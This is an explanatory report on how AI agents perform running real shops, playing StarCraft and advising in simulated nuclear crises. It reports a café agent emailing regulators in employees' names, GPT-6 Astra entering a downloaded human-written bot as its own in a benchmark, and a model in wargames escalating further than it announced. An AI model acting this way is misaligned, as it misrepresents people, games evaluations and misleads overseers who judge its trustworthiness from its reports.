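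Andon said this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a person. But The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon also called the case "a single event" and acknowledged having to remind Luna to act. Asking whether a worker is still a good fit also hints at the answer. Pirate Wires (2026) adds that Luna thought it best to break the news in a conversation, so a person had to do it. One of the remaining workers called Luna "a damn near non-entity" and was more worried that the shop made no money.

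The case is better evidence of forgetting than of ruthlessness. Luna had noticed the lateness and written a rule, but didn't retrieve the rule when it was needed. Andon says the handbook mysteriously disappeared from Luna's memory, so the fault may be in the harness rather than the model. Either way, ordinary software could have helped by showing Luna the attendance policy each time a shift started late.

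### The Stockholm café

Andon's café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee and serve customers, while Mona handles almost everything else, including hiring and stock (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Mona did much of the preparation well. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

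The café's good early sales may have depended partly on two unusual deals. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,659, in two weeks. Mona had sold a customer 300 codes for free coffee for $952, and a startup had paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the sales figure includes both deals, they account for 27 per cent of it. The café also still owed people any coffees they had not yet claimed.

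Sales figures also don't account for costs. By early May, the café had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Landymore blames needless supplies, but it is more likely that much of the money went on one-time setup costs, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. PYMNTS mentions a $13,000 deposit among Mona's first tasks, and if that came out of the budget, it explains about 80 per cent of the $16,000 spent.

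The more serious problem was a fall in customers. *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (Qahwa World, 2026) reported an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day in early May, many of them curious visitors. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the cost of running Mona equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. In its first two weeks, the café had taken in about $333 a day, or between $4 and $7 per customer. Even if each purchase were now worth $10, nine purchases would bring in only $90 a day to cover rent, ingredients, wages and the model.

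Mona's ordering probably made the losses worse. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, which led to expensive emergency deliveries. A barista had to come in on his day off for one that arrived at 5 a.m. Mona also placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees, and bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon suggested that Mona no longer takes past orders into account once they leave its context window.

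That could explain the repeated orders but not all the strange ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Better memory wouldn't have prevented these orders, because Mona didn't understand what the kitchen could do.

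Mona sent emails to city regulators in the names of two employees. This error was potentially more serious than any wasted order, because an official might hold those employees to statements they had never made.

### Which simulated findings recur

Forgetting is the clearest similarity between simulated and real businesses. Mona's ten orders in two days resemble the order that Kimi K3 repeated six times in AutoVend, and the office agent returned to discounts as readily as GLM-5.3-Flash returned to its impossible transfers. Luna's lost handbook also meant that the other staff had to work around an unreliable colleague for months, an effect that no vending simulation measures.

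Models also resisted persuasion poorly in both settings. In the simulations, dishonest suppliers persuaded models such as Claude Opus 4.8 to overpay, while in the office shops it was customers who persuaded them. A buyer who tests an agent only against fraudulent suppliers could therefore miss the susceptibility to customers that emptied the newsroom machine.

Opus 4.7 refused every refund request in the simulated Vending-Bench Arena, while the agents running real office shops gave refunds and credits freely. Real customers could keep arguing on Slack, which may have made them harder to ignore than simulated customers sending emails. But the office shops also used earlier Claude models, all Sonnets, with different instructions. Having a newer Opus model run an office shop would help show whether the setting or the model caused the difference.

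The real shops could not test price-fixing, because the agents had no rival agents to email. They did reveal problems that a simulated vending machine leaves out, such as breaking an obscure law or mistaking an electrical cover for a coaster. For an owner whose business involves staff, premises or regulators, these trials show more about what might go wrong than a money balance does.

The models running the boutique and the café didn't make the profits seen in simulation. One reason is that a vending machine in Vending-Bench always has customers if it is sensibly priced and stocked. A boutique has to attract customers first, and skill at reordering stock doesn't help much with that.

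### Why the losses prove little about profit

The boutique and the café are only two businesses, and one company set up both. Many new shops with human managers also lose money in their first months, and Andon didn't give a person the same lease and budget for comparison. Andon's *Make Me a Million-Bench* adds more agent-run businesses that lost money, but without knowing how a human manager would have done, we can't tell from these losses whether models manage worse than people.

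The publicity also distorts sales in both directions. It brought curious visitors to the café in its first weeks, which made Mona look more successful than it was. At Andon Market, the demonstration may put buyers off. The SFGate reporter had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was at the counter, and Luna thought he was asking for lollipops. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool for Andon, and if he is right, the attention may be worth more to the company than the lost sales.

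Help from staff makes the agents look better than they are, while customers who set out to trick them make them look worse. An owner can't calculate the net effect, because a clerk who ignores a bad instruction may prevent a loss that never appears in the accounts, and an office full of AI researchers will find tricks that most shoppers wouldn't try.

Vending machines would allow a fairer and cheaper test than another boutique. An operator could assign managers to machines at random, as Xu did with prices. A model would run some machines, a person would run others, and a stocking rule like AutoVend's would run the rest. Every manager would get the same restocking service, and the operator would charge model fees and the cost of any human intervention to the machine involved. The machines would also need to be in ordinary locations, with no sign saying that an AI runs them, so that curiosity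 about the AI would not affect sales.

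## Judging StarCraft play by language models

A café manager can usually take half a minute to think, but a commander under attack may lose the battle in that time. Simulated businesses rarely test how quickly a model decides. In Vending-Bench, for example, each action uses up simulated minutes, but reasoning uses none. StarCraft, a war game in which both sides act continuously, can show how slow decisions affect the outcome, as long as the researchers don't pause the game while the model reasons.

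### How the game works

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a base and a few workers on a shared map. Workers collect minerals and gas, which players use to make buildings, soldiers and more workers. Some buildings unlock stronger soldiers or upgrades. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units. Players try to destroy their opponent's buildings.

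Much of the strategy is deciding when to save. A Protoss player needs 400 minerals for a second base, which raises income for the rest of the game but can't fight. A player who builds it too early may lose to a quick attack, but one who never builds it will probably face a much larger army later.

Players see only the areas near their own units and buildings. They have to send scouts to find out what the enemy is preparing, and what the scouts see soon goes out of date. Everyone plays at the same time, and professionals give hundreds of commands a minute.

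StarCraft players divide the game into macro and micro. Macro is running the economy and choosing what to build, such as ordering ten more soldiers. Micro is steering individual units in a fight, such as pulling a wounded soldier out of enemy range.

The game's built-in AI is a scripted opponent with ten difficulty levels. Level 7 is the strongest that plays fairly. Above that, the AI cheats, for example by seeing parts of the map that should be hidden.

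### Why AlphaStar says little about language models

In 2019 AlphaStar, a neural network that Google's DeepMind trained to play only StarCraft II, reached Grandmaster, the top league of ranked players. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) notes that AlphaStar depended on massive amounts of human game data, a league of versions of itself that played one another, and a lot of computing power.

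A general language model has learned about StarCraft mostly from text, such as guides and forum posts, and has to turn that knowledge into commands. AlphaStar's rank shows that a computer can play the game extremely well, but it is not evidence that GPT or Claude can. AlphaStar also could not have run a shop or read a supplier's email.

### TextStarCraft II, step by step

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduces TextStarCraft II, an environment in which a language model plays a full game through text. Software turns the state of the game into a written report covering resources, units, buildings, work in progress, research and what the player can see of the enemy. The model replies with macro actions, such as building a cannon or researching an upgrade. Scripts then choose the exact site for each building and control all the units, including which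 enemies they attack.

Consulting a large model at every step of the game would be slow and expensive. Ma and colleagues' method, Chain of Summarization, makes one answer cover several steps. A set of rules condenses each raw report *o* into a short summary *ô*. After *K* steps, the method combines the summaries into an overview of the whole period:

*σ* = *S*(*ô*<sub>1</sub>, *ô*<sub>2</sub>, …, *ô*<sub>K</sub>)

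The model works through the overview in a fixed order, starting with the current situation, then the enemy's likely strategy, and then the model's own decisions. Software extracts *K* actions from the answer and puts them in a queue, and the game takes one at each step. If *K* were 10, the model would need to answer only once every ten steps, but the last action would take effect nine steps after the first, even if an enemy attack had made it pointless.

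Ma and colleagues tried two prompts with GPT-3.5, playing Protoss against a Zerg built-in AI. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87.5 | 66.7 | 25 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 50 | 8.3 |

The detailed prompt led the model through the analysis an experienced player would make. With the same model and scripts, it raised the win rate at level 3 from 25 to 100 per cent, so a StarCraft score depends on the harness at least as much as a vending score does.

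### Ten models and one Gold-level player

Ma and colleagues tested ten models against level 5. They had trained four of them further on records of GPT-3.5's games.

| Model | Extra training on StarCraft games | Wins out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | no | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | no | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | yes | 9 |
| Qwen 1.8B | yes | 8 |
| Gemini Pro | no | 5 |
| GLM-4 | no | 4 |
| Claude 2.1 | no | 3 |
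| ChatGLM3 6B | yes | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | yes | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | no | gave no usable commands |

The paper's abstract says that most of the models defeated level 5, which is true only if one win is enough. Nine models won at least one game, but only two won more than half. Qwen 1.8B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, won 8 games to GPT-4 Turbo's 12, a difference that could easily be luck. With some training on the game and scripts controlling the fighting, a tiny model could come close to the best general model of the time.

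The choice of training games also mattered. Models trained on all the recorded games won 28 of 100 matches. When Ma and colleagues kept only wins, and only the quarter in which the player had used the most of its population limit, the models won 54 of 100.

The claim that language models match Gold-level players comes from a separate set of matches. Gold is the third lowest of the game's seven leagues. The fine-tuned Qwen 1.8B played ten games in real time against each of four people. It lost every game to a professional and to a Grandmaster, won five against a Gold player, and won all ten against a newcomer. The claim therefore rests on ten games against one Gold player, and five wins in ten is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. GPT-4 and the other general models didn't play these matches, so the results don't show how well they play.

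Ma and colleagues argue that their agent made more sensible strategic choices than AlphaStar in some situations. In one example, AlphaStar failed to build defences against an air raid, while the language model inferred from the enemy's buildings that an early attack was coming and prepared for it. The model's written reasons also make its strategy easier for a supervisor to check. But these are selected episodes, and AlphaStar reached the same league as a player who beat the language model in all ten of their games.

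All of these models date from 2023 and early 2024. Their results are history, and much stronger models have since played the game.

### What happens without the scripts

In *LLM-PySC2*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) measured how much the scripts had helped. In their simplest set-up, which resembles TextStarCraft II, one agent tells the army to attack, defend or retreat, and another orders buildings without choosing where they go. In a harder version, additional agents steer groups of units and use their special abilities. Another version keeps the simple army commands but makes an agent choose the exact position of every building. The table shows the percentage of games that GPT-4o mini won, with 12 games at each level.

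| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple army commands, simple building | 100 | 100 | 92 | 50 | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| Agents steer the units | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An agent places the buildings | 75 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At level 3, the model won 11 of 12 games in the simple version and none in either harder one. The agent placing buildings often chose dangerous or impossible sites. The agents commanding units often made mistakes, and in Li and colleagues' tests, models sometimes mistook their own units for the enemy's. Poor teamwork may explain part of the drop, because the harder versions need more agents to work together. Agents filled their messages with irrelevant or incorrect information, and their teammates tended to treat it as true.

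The models showed the same weakness in micro, the control of individual units, in small battles. In one, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, faced three Zealots, which fight hand to hand. A good player has the Stalkers shoot, step back and shoot again. The models left the Stalkers standing still while the Zealots hit them, and none of the six models tested won a game.

A small model can do much better if software or another model checks its orders. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of individual units for all three races in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*. In their StarEvolve framework, a planner writes a command in ordinary language, such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor turns it into a precise order naming the units involved. Verifiers reject commands that break an expert rule and orders that the player lacks the resources for, and return them with an explanation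 so that the model can try again.

Shen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, playing 60 games in each configuration against a level they call VeryHard. The model won 55 per cent of games with both the planner and the verifiers, 40 per cent without the planner, 37 per cent without the verifiers, and about 2 per cent (one game in 60) with neither. So it could handle detailed control reasonably well when something caught its bad orders. An owner who saw only the 55 per cent figure might credit the model for success that came largely from the checks.

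Training on StarCraft raised the win rate further, to 73 per cent. Shen and colleagues took the training examples from winning games but kept only the actions that seemed to help. They scored each action by how much the player's position improved over the next 20 steps, or 30 seconds:

score = Σ 0.95<sup>*k*</sup> × (gain after *k* steps), for *k* = 1 to 20

The gain combines measures such as the value of all units and buildings and the size of the army. Quick improvements count for more because 0.95<sup>*k*</sup> shrinks as *k* grows. The formula can credit an action with a gain that something else caused, but using it to select actions still helped. In Terran games, a model trained on the selected actions won 73 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for one trained on every winning game.

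Shen and colleagues also compare StarEvolve with TextStarCraft II, but the two papers' names for the difficulty levels probably don't match. Ma and colleagues call level 6 "Very Hard" and level 7 "Elite". Shen and colleagues number VeryHard as level 7 and describe it as the highest level without cheating, so it matches Ma and colleagues' Elite. If so, StarEvolve faced a stronger opponent than the comparison suggests, and its advantage is larger than the paper reports.

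*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* introduces StarWM, an agent with a world model, which learns to predict how the game will change so that the agent can improve a decision before acting on it. Wizwand's automatically compiled leaderboard, *Decision Making on StarCraft II (SC2) built-in AI LV7 (VeryHard) (test)*, lists two versions of StarWM, with win rates of 50 and 20 per cent against the game's level 7 built-in AI. It also lists two ordinary models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, at 20 and 0 per cent. If each version of StarWM builds on one of these models, as seems likely, prediction helped both. But the leaderboard is weak evidence, because it is compiled automatically and doesn't give the number of games.

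### How old the picture is when the order arrives

StarCraft II advances in small steps. Replays in *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) show 272 steps in 12.14 seconds and 480 in 21.43 seconds, which is 22.4 steps a second in both cases. The age of a model's information when its order takes effect is therefore

age in steps = 22.4 × response time in seconds

A model that takes 10 seconds to answer gives an order based on a game state that is 224 steps old. If it then looks at the game again and takes another 10 seconds, the army follows the first order until the second arrives. By then, the game state used for the first order is 448 steps old.

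| Response time | Age of the picture | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 9 steps | a fast model choosing from a list in JEV-Star |
| 10 seconds | 224 steps | the calculation above |
| 27.6 seconds | 618 steps | GPT-6 Astra writing a plan in JEV-Star |

The 272-step replay shows an entire battle between two groups of 22 units. A model that needed 10 seconds per order would have given only one before the battle ended, and one that needed 27.6 seconds would have given its first order about 15 seconds after the end.

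Macro decisions can tolerate much longer delays. In one JEV-Star game, GPT-6 Astra's plan called for a second base at 1 minute 34 seconds, and the system didn't have the 400 minerals to order it until 2 minutes 56 seconds. A plan that arrived half a minute later would still have come in time if the system had started saving.

Several tests avoid the problem by stopping the game. *Orak* (2025), which tests models on a range of video games, pauses StarCraft II while the model thinks. LLM-PySC2 waits for all its agents to answer, up to a time limit, before it carries out their orders. TextStarCraft II's published procedure also advances the game only after the model has filled its queue, so the games against the built-in AI apparently paused too. StarEvolve's games probably did as well, because its steps are 1.5 seconds apart, which leaves little time for a planner, an executor and their verifiers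 to answer in turn.

Pausing the game while the model thinks is reasonable if researchers want to know whether it makes good decisions given enough time. But a win with pauses doesn't show that the model could manage a situation that keeps changing as it thinks. Running the same agent against the same opponent with and without pauses would measure how much the extra time helps.

### GPT-6 Astra as a slow planner

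JEV-Star, from September 2026, handles the delay by splitting the work between two models. Astra writes a plan about once every 51 seconds of play. A fast model called JEV reads the plan and the latest situation, then picks an action from a list of legal ones, at most once a second. Ordinary game code carries out the action, for example by turning one decision to attack into orders for 24 units.

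Full games ran in real time. The system played Protoss against the built-in Zerg AI and won at levels 5 and 6 and twice at level 7. It then lost at level 8, where the built-in AI has extra vision. The system never attacked in that game, and after five minutes its army was worth 900 in resources, compared with the opponent's 1,525.

Four wins in four games is a small sample. A system that wins half its games would win four in a row about one time in 16. All the games also used the same map and the same two races, with a non-standard number of starting workers. Still, two wins at level 7 are a large advance on GPT-3.5, which won about 8 per cent of its games at level 6.

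Ma and colleagues also ran one game with JEV alone, against level 2, and it reached the 20-minute limit without winning. The software offered only actions that JEV had enough minerals for at that moment. JEV kept buying smaller things and never had more than 335 minerals when it made a choice, so the option to build a second base, which requires 400, never appeared. When Astra's plan called for a second base, the software held back other spending until 400 minerals had built up.

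JEV alone also had trouble keeping to an attack, and five times it ordered a retreat within two seconds of ordering an attack. The combined system never did this in its four wins, partly because the software made it keep to an attack or retreat for a minimum time. These differences suggest that planning helped, but we can't tell by how much, because Ma and colleagues also improved other parts of the software, and the single game with JEV alone was against an easier opponent.

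Small battles went much worse. On 35 battle maps with three attempts each, JEV won 3 of 105 battles on its own and 7 with Astra's plans. The plans also raised the average share of enemy units destroyed from 16.5 to 37.7 per cent.

The battles paused until JEV had chosen an action for every unit, so slow answers can't explain those losses. JEV made basic mistakes. In 930 decisions, a unit was waiting for its weapon to recharge and had room to move away from an enemy threatening it at close range. JEV moved the unit away 63 times and told it to keep attacking 794 times. The models in LLM-PySC2 had made a similar mistake with their Stalkers.

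JEV-Star's wins are evidence that Astra can set useful goals when fast software carries them out. They don't show whether Astra can steer units, because it didn't steer any. The system cost about $3.71 a game in model fees, 96 per cent of it for Astra's plans.

### Current models playing Brood War live

*Brood War Bench* (Swerdlow) tested models from 2026 on StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II, without a fast model to help them. The game clock kept running while they thought. Each of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning effort played every other combination once, for 171 games.

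GPT-6 Astra at very high effort won all 18 of its games, Claude Fable won 15, and Claude Opus 5 won 12. But Swerdlow judged that no model played above a beginner's level and that a beginner using a simple early attack would have beaten all of them. This is one observer's opinion and was not tested in matches against beginners. It is still a useful warning, because a model can win every game against other models without playing well.

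The winners gave very few commands. Astra averaged 12.6 actions a minute at very high effort, while professionals manage hundreds. At low effort it averaged 25.7 but won only 14 games. The difference in wins could be luck, but it doesn't suggest that acting faster was enough to win more. The low-effort games also cost twice as much, at $21 each.

Several models still played as if the game had turns. Astra and other OpenAI models often sent a single worker across the map to harass the enemy base, and opponents spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond. Brood War runs at 24 steps a second, so a model that thinks for half a minute gives the rest of its base no new orders for 720 steps. In the most extreme case, Grok 4.6 sent only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a soldier. Swerdlow found that newer models were generally more aware of how much game time they lost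 while thinking.

OpenAI's models often split the work between subagents for the economy, soldier production and army command. These subagents communicated so little that the one commanding the army sent each new soldier into battle alone while the others were planning a larger force. When Swerdlow helped direct the model, it timed attacks much better and its subagents cooperated. A human commander could fix this fault with a few instructions, but the model might then need that person throughout the game.

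### Writing the commander in advance

A model can also avoid the time problem by writing a program that plays for it. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model has one hour to write a Brood War bot in C++. It can play practice games, study the results and improve the code. The finished bot then plays without the model, as fast as the game requires.

GPT-6 Astra wrote the best bots in October 2026, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. Bots by Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came next, each model's winning 37 to 39 per cent of their games against a fixed group of 13 opponents. But Astra's bots won only 7 per cent of their games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest bots written by people. As with AutoVend's stocking rule, a program written by experts did better than most of what the models produced. But the experts had far longer than the models' one hour,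 so the result doesn't show what a model could write in a month.

The models that practised most against strong bots generally scored highest. Astra began playing against strong bots early in the hour, while its bot was still losing. Some of the weaker models rarely or never did so, and a manager who tests a plan only under easy conditions may make the same mistake.

The harness and effort setting may have affected the ranking too. In September, in the first *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), every model used the same harness at high effort, and Opus 5.5 was level with Astra. In October, each model used its own developer's harness, mostly at maximum effort, and Astra was clearly ahead. McPheeters also changed the scoring and some of the opponents, so the harness is only one possible reason for Astra's lead.

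Astra was struggling in its StarSkirmish matches on 3 October when it downloaded Stardust, a leading bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had developed in 2020, and entered the bot's code in the competition. The Chinese news report *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (IT之家, 2026) reports that McPheeters removed the copied code and let Astra continue. Lane (2026) also covered the incident for PC Gamer in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*. Any wins with Stardust would have measured Nielsen's skill, and a results table alone wouldn't have revealed this. The models had no internet access in the October benchmark, which prevents this particular shortcut.

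### Four questions to ask about any StarCraft result

How much to trust a StarCraft result depends on what controlled the individual units, whether the game kept running while the model was deciding, who the opponent was and whether the model had trained on the game. The table gives these details for the main results.

| Result | Who did the micro | Did the clock run for the model? | Opponent | Trained on the game? |
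|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo in TextStarCraft II | scripts | apparently not | built-in AI, level 5 | no |
| Qwen 1.8B, "Gold level" | scripts | yes | four people | yes |
| GPT-4o mini in LLM-PySC2 | scripts or the model, depending on the version | no | built-in AI, levels 1 to 7 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B in StarEvolve | the model, with verifiers | probably not | built-in AI, up to level 7 | in some versions |
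| GPT-6 Astra in JEV-Star full games | JEV and game code | yes | built-in AI, levels 5 to 8 | no |
| GPT-6 Astra in Brood War Bench | the model | yes | other models | no |
| GPT-6 Astra in StarSkirmish | a bot the model wrote | only as a one-hour limit | bots, mostly written by people | no, but it practised for an hour |

If scripts did the micro, the result applies best to jobs where reliable software or trained staff will carry out the model's orders. JEV-Star could serve as limited evidence for using a model at a dispatch desk if the desk has its own equivalent of JEV and the game code.

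How much speed matters depends on the job. A 28-second delay makes little difference to an order for next week's stock, but it could be disastrous for moving vehicles.

The game's built-in AI is a convenient opponent because every researcher can use the same one, but it follows scripts. TextStarCraft II gives it only six styles of play, so a model could learn to beat all six and still lose to a person who changes tactics halfway through. Games between models don't solve this problem, because the models may all share the same weaknesses.

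Training on the game can raise a model's score while making its play more predictable. The fine-tuned models in TextStarCraft II beat level 5 mainly by mass-producing Stalkers, and Ma and colleagues note that the models lost strategic variety. An ordinary model may score lower but have more ways to respond to something new. Anyone planning to use an ordinary model should therefore disregard the scores of fine-tuned ones, unless they can also train their model on records of the job it will do.

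## Judging models in wargames, crises and other strategy games

A StarCraft player wins by destroying the opponent's buildings, regardless of losses. A national leader's goal in a crisis is less simple, since one who gains a disputed province by starting a nuclear war has failed by most standards. Researchers who test models in these roles therefore have to decide what counts as good command. Some count victories. Others count escalation, meaning steps that make a conflict more violent or dangerous, and a model that wins often can still escalate to an alarming degree.

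### Advising a nuclear-armed state

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes NDM Bench, a test that doesn't treat any answer as correct. International relations experts wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of which are about crises. In a crisis, the model recommends one of five options to a state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

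Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its crisis answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers involving either threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, the model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent of prompts, so a leader who consulted it once could get a nuclear threat that a second attempt would not have produced. But consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

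How often models chose a nuclear option depended more on which state they were advising than on pressure in the prompt's wording. They chose one in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response changed the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the country differences bias, because real nuclear doctrines also differ.

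A single multiple-choice question leaves out much of a leader's job, such as consulting allies or responding to an opponent's next move. Testing these parts of the job requires a longer game.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

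On each turn, each model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may be different. The simulation reveals both models' chosen actions at once. The 30 options run from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number that the models couldn't see, from −95 to 1,000, with the mildest nuclear strike at 450.

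Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, but half of these ended well before the deadline because one side had won. The table's win counts exclude each model's game against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of all games in which it reached 450 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
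| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95 per cent as the figure for nuclear threats. Payne gives the same figure for both nuclear threats and nuclear use, but it may be too high for use because he counts every action from 450 upwards as nuclear use, including two threats, at 850 and 950, in which no weapon is fired.

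These results differ greatly from NDM Bench's, partly because Payne counts games with nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues count individual answers. The average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. That is still half of Payne's figure, so the way of counting doesn't explain the whole difference.

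The games also showed that a model's honesty in minor decisions can be a poor guide to how it will act in major ones. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. A supervisor who gives a model more authority because it has handled small decisions honestly could be misled in the same way.

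### Rules that rewarded escalation

In Payne's simulation, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a larger gap between the two actions brought a larger gain. A lead of five points won the game. If one side launched a conventional assault (80) and the other made a nuclear threat (350), the side making the threat gained ground. A side that always chose the milder action would steadily lose.

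The game penalised escalation to some extent. If both sides used tactical nuclear weapons, for example, each lost about 23 per cent of its conventional forces that turn. But civilian deaths didn't count against a winner, and a concession gave up ground unless the opponent conceded at least as much. The lack of concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", may therefore partly have been sensible play. The models couldn't see the numbers, but they saw the results of earlier turns and could have learned what worked.

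Some of the instructions also pushed towards nuclear war. In one scenario, they warned of an imminent enemy attack and said, "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of this scenario, the only time in the tournament that a model did so deliberately.

The role descriptions influenced how the models explained themselves. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" partly because it called its reputation for unpredictability a tool, but Gemini was partly repeating its instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. The instructions can't explain all of Gemini's behavior, because Payne found that each model kept its distinctive style whichever leader it played.

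GPT-5.2's change under deadlines is clearer in its conduct than in its wins. It reached 450 in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence from its wins is weaker, since a split at least as uneven would occur about one time in 16 if deadlines made no difference. But the games with deadlines also used different stories, including threats to the state's survival, so the deadline may not be the cause. Payne could test this by running the same story with and without a deadline.

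The simulation also included accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being replaced by one that was one to three steps more extreme. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne counts these accidents as the model's behaviour in the paper's totals. Payne explains the accidents in the text but still writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, so the criticism is fair.

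### Changing the goal and the language

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. At first, the players set their own goals and escalated little, staging nuclear demonstrations but avoiding war. They avoided war again after one side received more tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when that side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

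League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times and caution that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players also described moves in their own words, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so the objectives may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave models an even stronger reason to launch. The model advises the only side with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game. Launching wins immediately, and the enemy can't retaliate. The instructions say that the leadership expects to win and don't mention civilians. Five of the nine models launched in most runs of every version.

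Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less readily, and its launch rate depended heavily on the language of the prompt. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the English prompt but added an instruction to reason in either English or Japanese. Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the original rate, although the situation in the game was unchanged.

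GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much the design matters.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|
| NDM Bench, one multiple-choice question | under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | reached 450 or higher in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, English prompt, told to win | launched in 90 of 90 runs |

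The percentages measure slightly different things, but they vary too much for any one of them to describe how ready GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons. Anyone considering a model for a crisis role would need to test it with the instructions, goals and language it will have in that role.

### The studies from 2024

Concern about escalation by language models predates all of these tests. In January 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five models in charge of simulated nations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They scored how dangerous each action was, using research on real conflicts. All five models escalated in some form, often unpredictably. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Higher scores meant more dangerous actions, so a model that won Payne's game through nuclear threats could have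 done very badly in this study.

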